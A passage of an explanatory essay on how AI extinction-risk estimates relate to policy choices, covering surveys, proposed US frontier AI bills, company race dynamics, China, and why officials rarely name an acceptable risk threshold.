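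Public opinion gives politicians a reason to act, but extinction risk is only one of voters' concerns. Solid majorities in both parties oppose new data centres near their homes, and Common Dreams reports that this issue has dominated the 2026 election season. A voter might support a pause on AI mainly because of data centres. Researchers' opinions may also be changing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% preferred slower progress. However, the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher, and a preference for slowing down doesn't show that anyone's estimate of extinction risk has risen.

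By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
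| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

Under any of these proposals, someone would have to decide how dangerous a model must be before the government blocks it. Under liability, a company that expects to pay for accidents has to estimate for itself how likely they are instead. That may be useful for smaller disasters, but no court could award damages after extinction.

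### The same estimate and different policies

Hubinger and Coxon agree that AI could kill everyone, but one stayed at Anthropic and the other left the industry. They may disagree about what leaving achieves. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 10%. The first stays because he expects a less careful replacement would raise the risk to 10.1%. The second resigns publicly because he expects this to make a coordinated slowdown more likely, lowering the risk to 9.9%. No one could predict from a survey of their risk estimates which of them would resign.

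Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both slow down but neither wants to slow down alone. They also have money at stake, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. An executive can therefore believe the risk is 20%, keep building, and sincerely ask the government to restrain all companies at once.

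A government's choice depends heavily on what China would do. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so they want an agreement that both countries can verify. An official who accepts their 10% estimate but expects China to cheat could reasonably prefer to keep the American lead and spend more on safety research.

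People with very different estimates sometimes support the same policy. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also reduce the risk of mass unemployment and of war between great powers, so someone who considers extinction almost impossible might still favour one. The number of people who support a policy is therefore a poor measure of how many expect a catastrophe.

### Why officials rarely name a threshold

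William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives in Michigan, is one of the few politicians to have named a figure. In a video on 10 September he called for a pause on AI development and data centre construction, and said that "even a 5% chance" of certain disasters was too great. He was not talking about extinction, so the match with the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues looks like a coincidence. His examples were the release of a bioweapon, authoritarians using AI to entrench their power, and an AI hacker bringing down the economy. These would do very different amounts of damage, so someone comparing expected losses would set a different threshold for each.

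A serving official has more to lose by naming a number. If a minister announced that the government would accept a 4% chance of a disaster killing 10 million people, opponents would soon point out that this meant accepting an expected loss of 400,000 lives. A government that has not announced a threshold may be running the same risk, but critics have no stated figure to judge it against.

A threshold would also give great power to whoever supplies the estimate. If a law required a pause once the risk reached 5%, the government would have to impose one if it used the safety leaders' median of 25%, but not if it used the superforecasters' 0.38%. People would then argue over which forecasters to appoint rather than over AI policy itself. Britain's safety regulator can publish limits on risk partly because accident records help show whether an industry is meeting them.

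In their foreword to the practitioner survey, Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, the think tank's chief executive, recall a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942. He had to judge how likely an atomic explosion was to set fire to the atmosphere and kill everything on the planet, and then decide whether to go ahead. Compton's colleagues could calculate how the reaction would behave, but an official deciding about AI has no comparable theory to work from.

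Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions to forbid "regardless of the odds". Their respondents were widely split over how much risk to accept, but 89% agreed that AI should not control nuclear command systems on its own. Inspectors can also check whether someone has broken such a rule, as they could with the computing limit in the draft agreement. But whoever sets a computing limit still has to judge how much risk lies on either side of it, and if they misjudge it, a company could obey the limit and still build a dangerous model.
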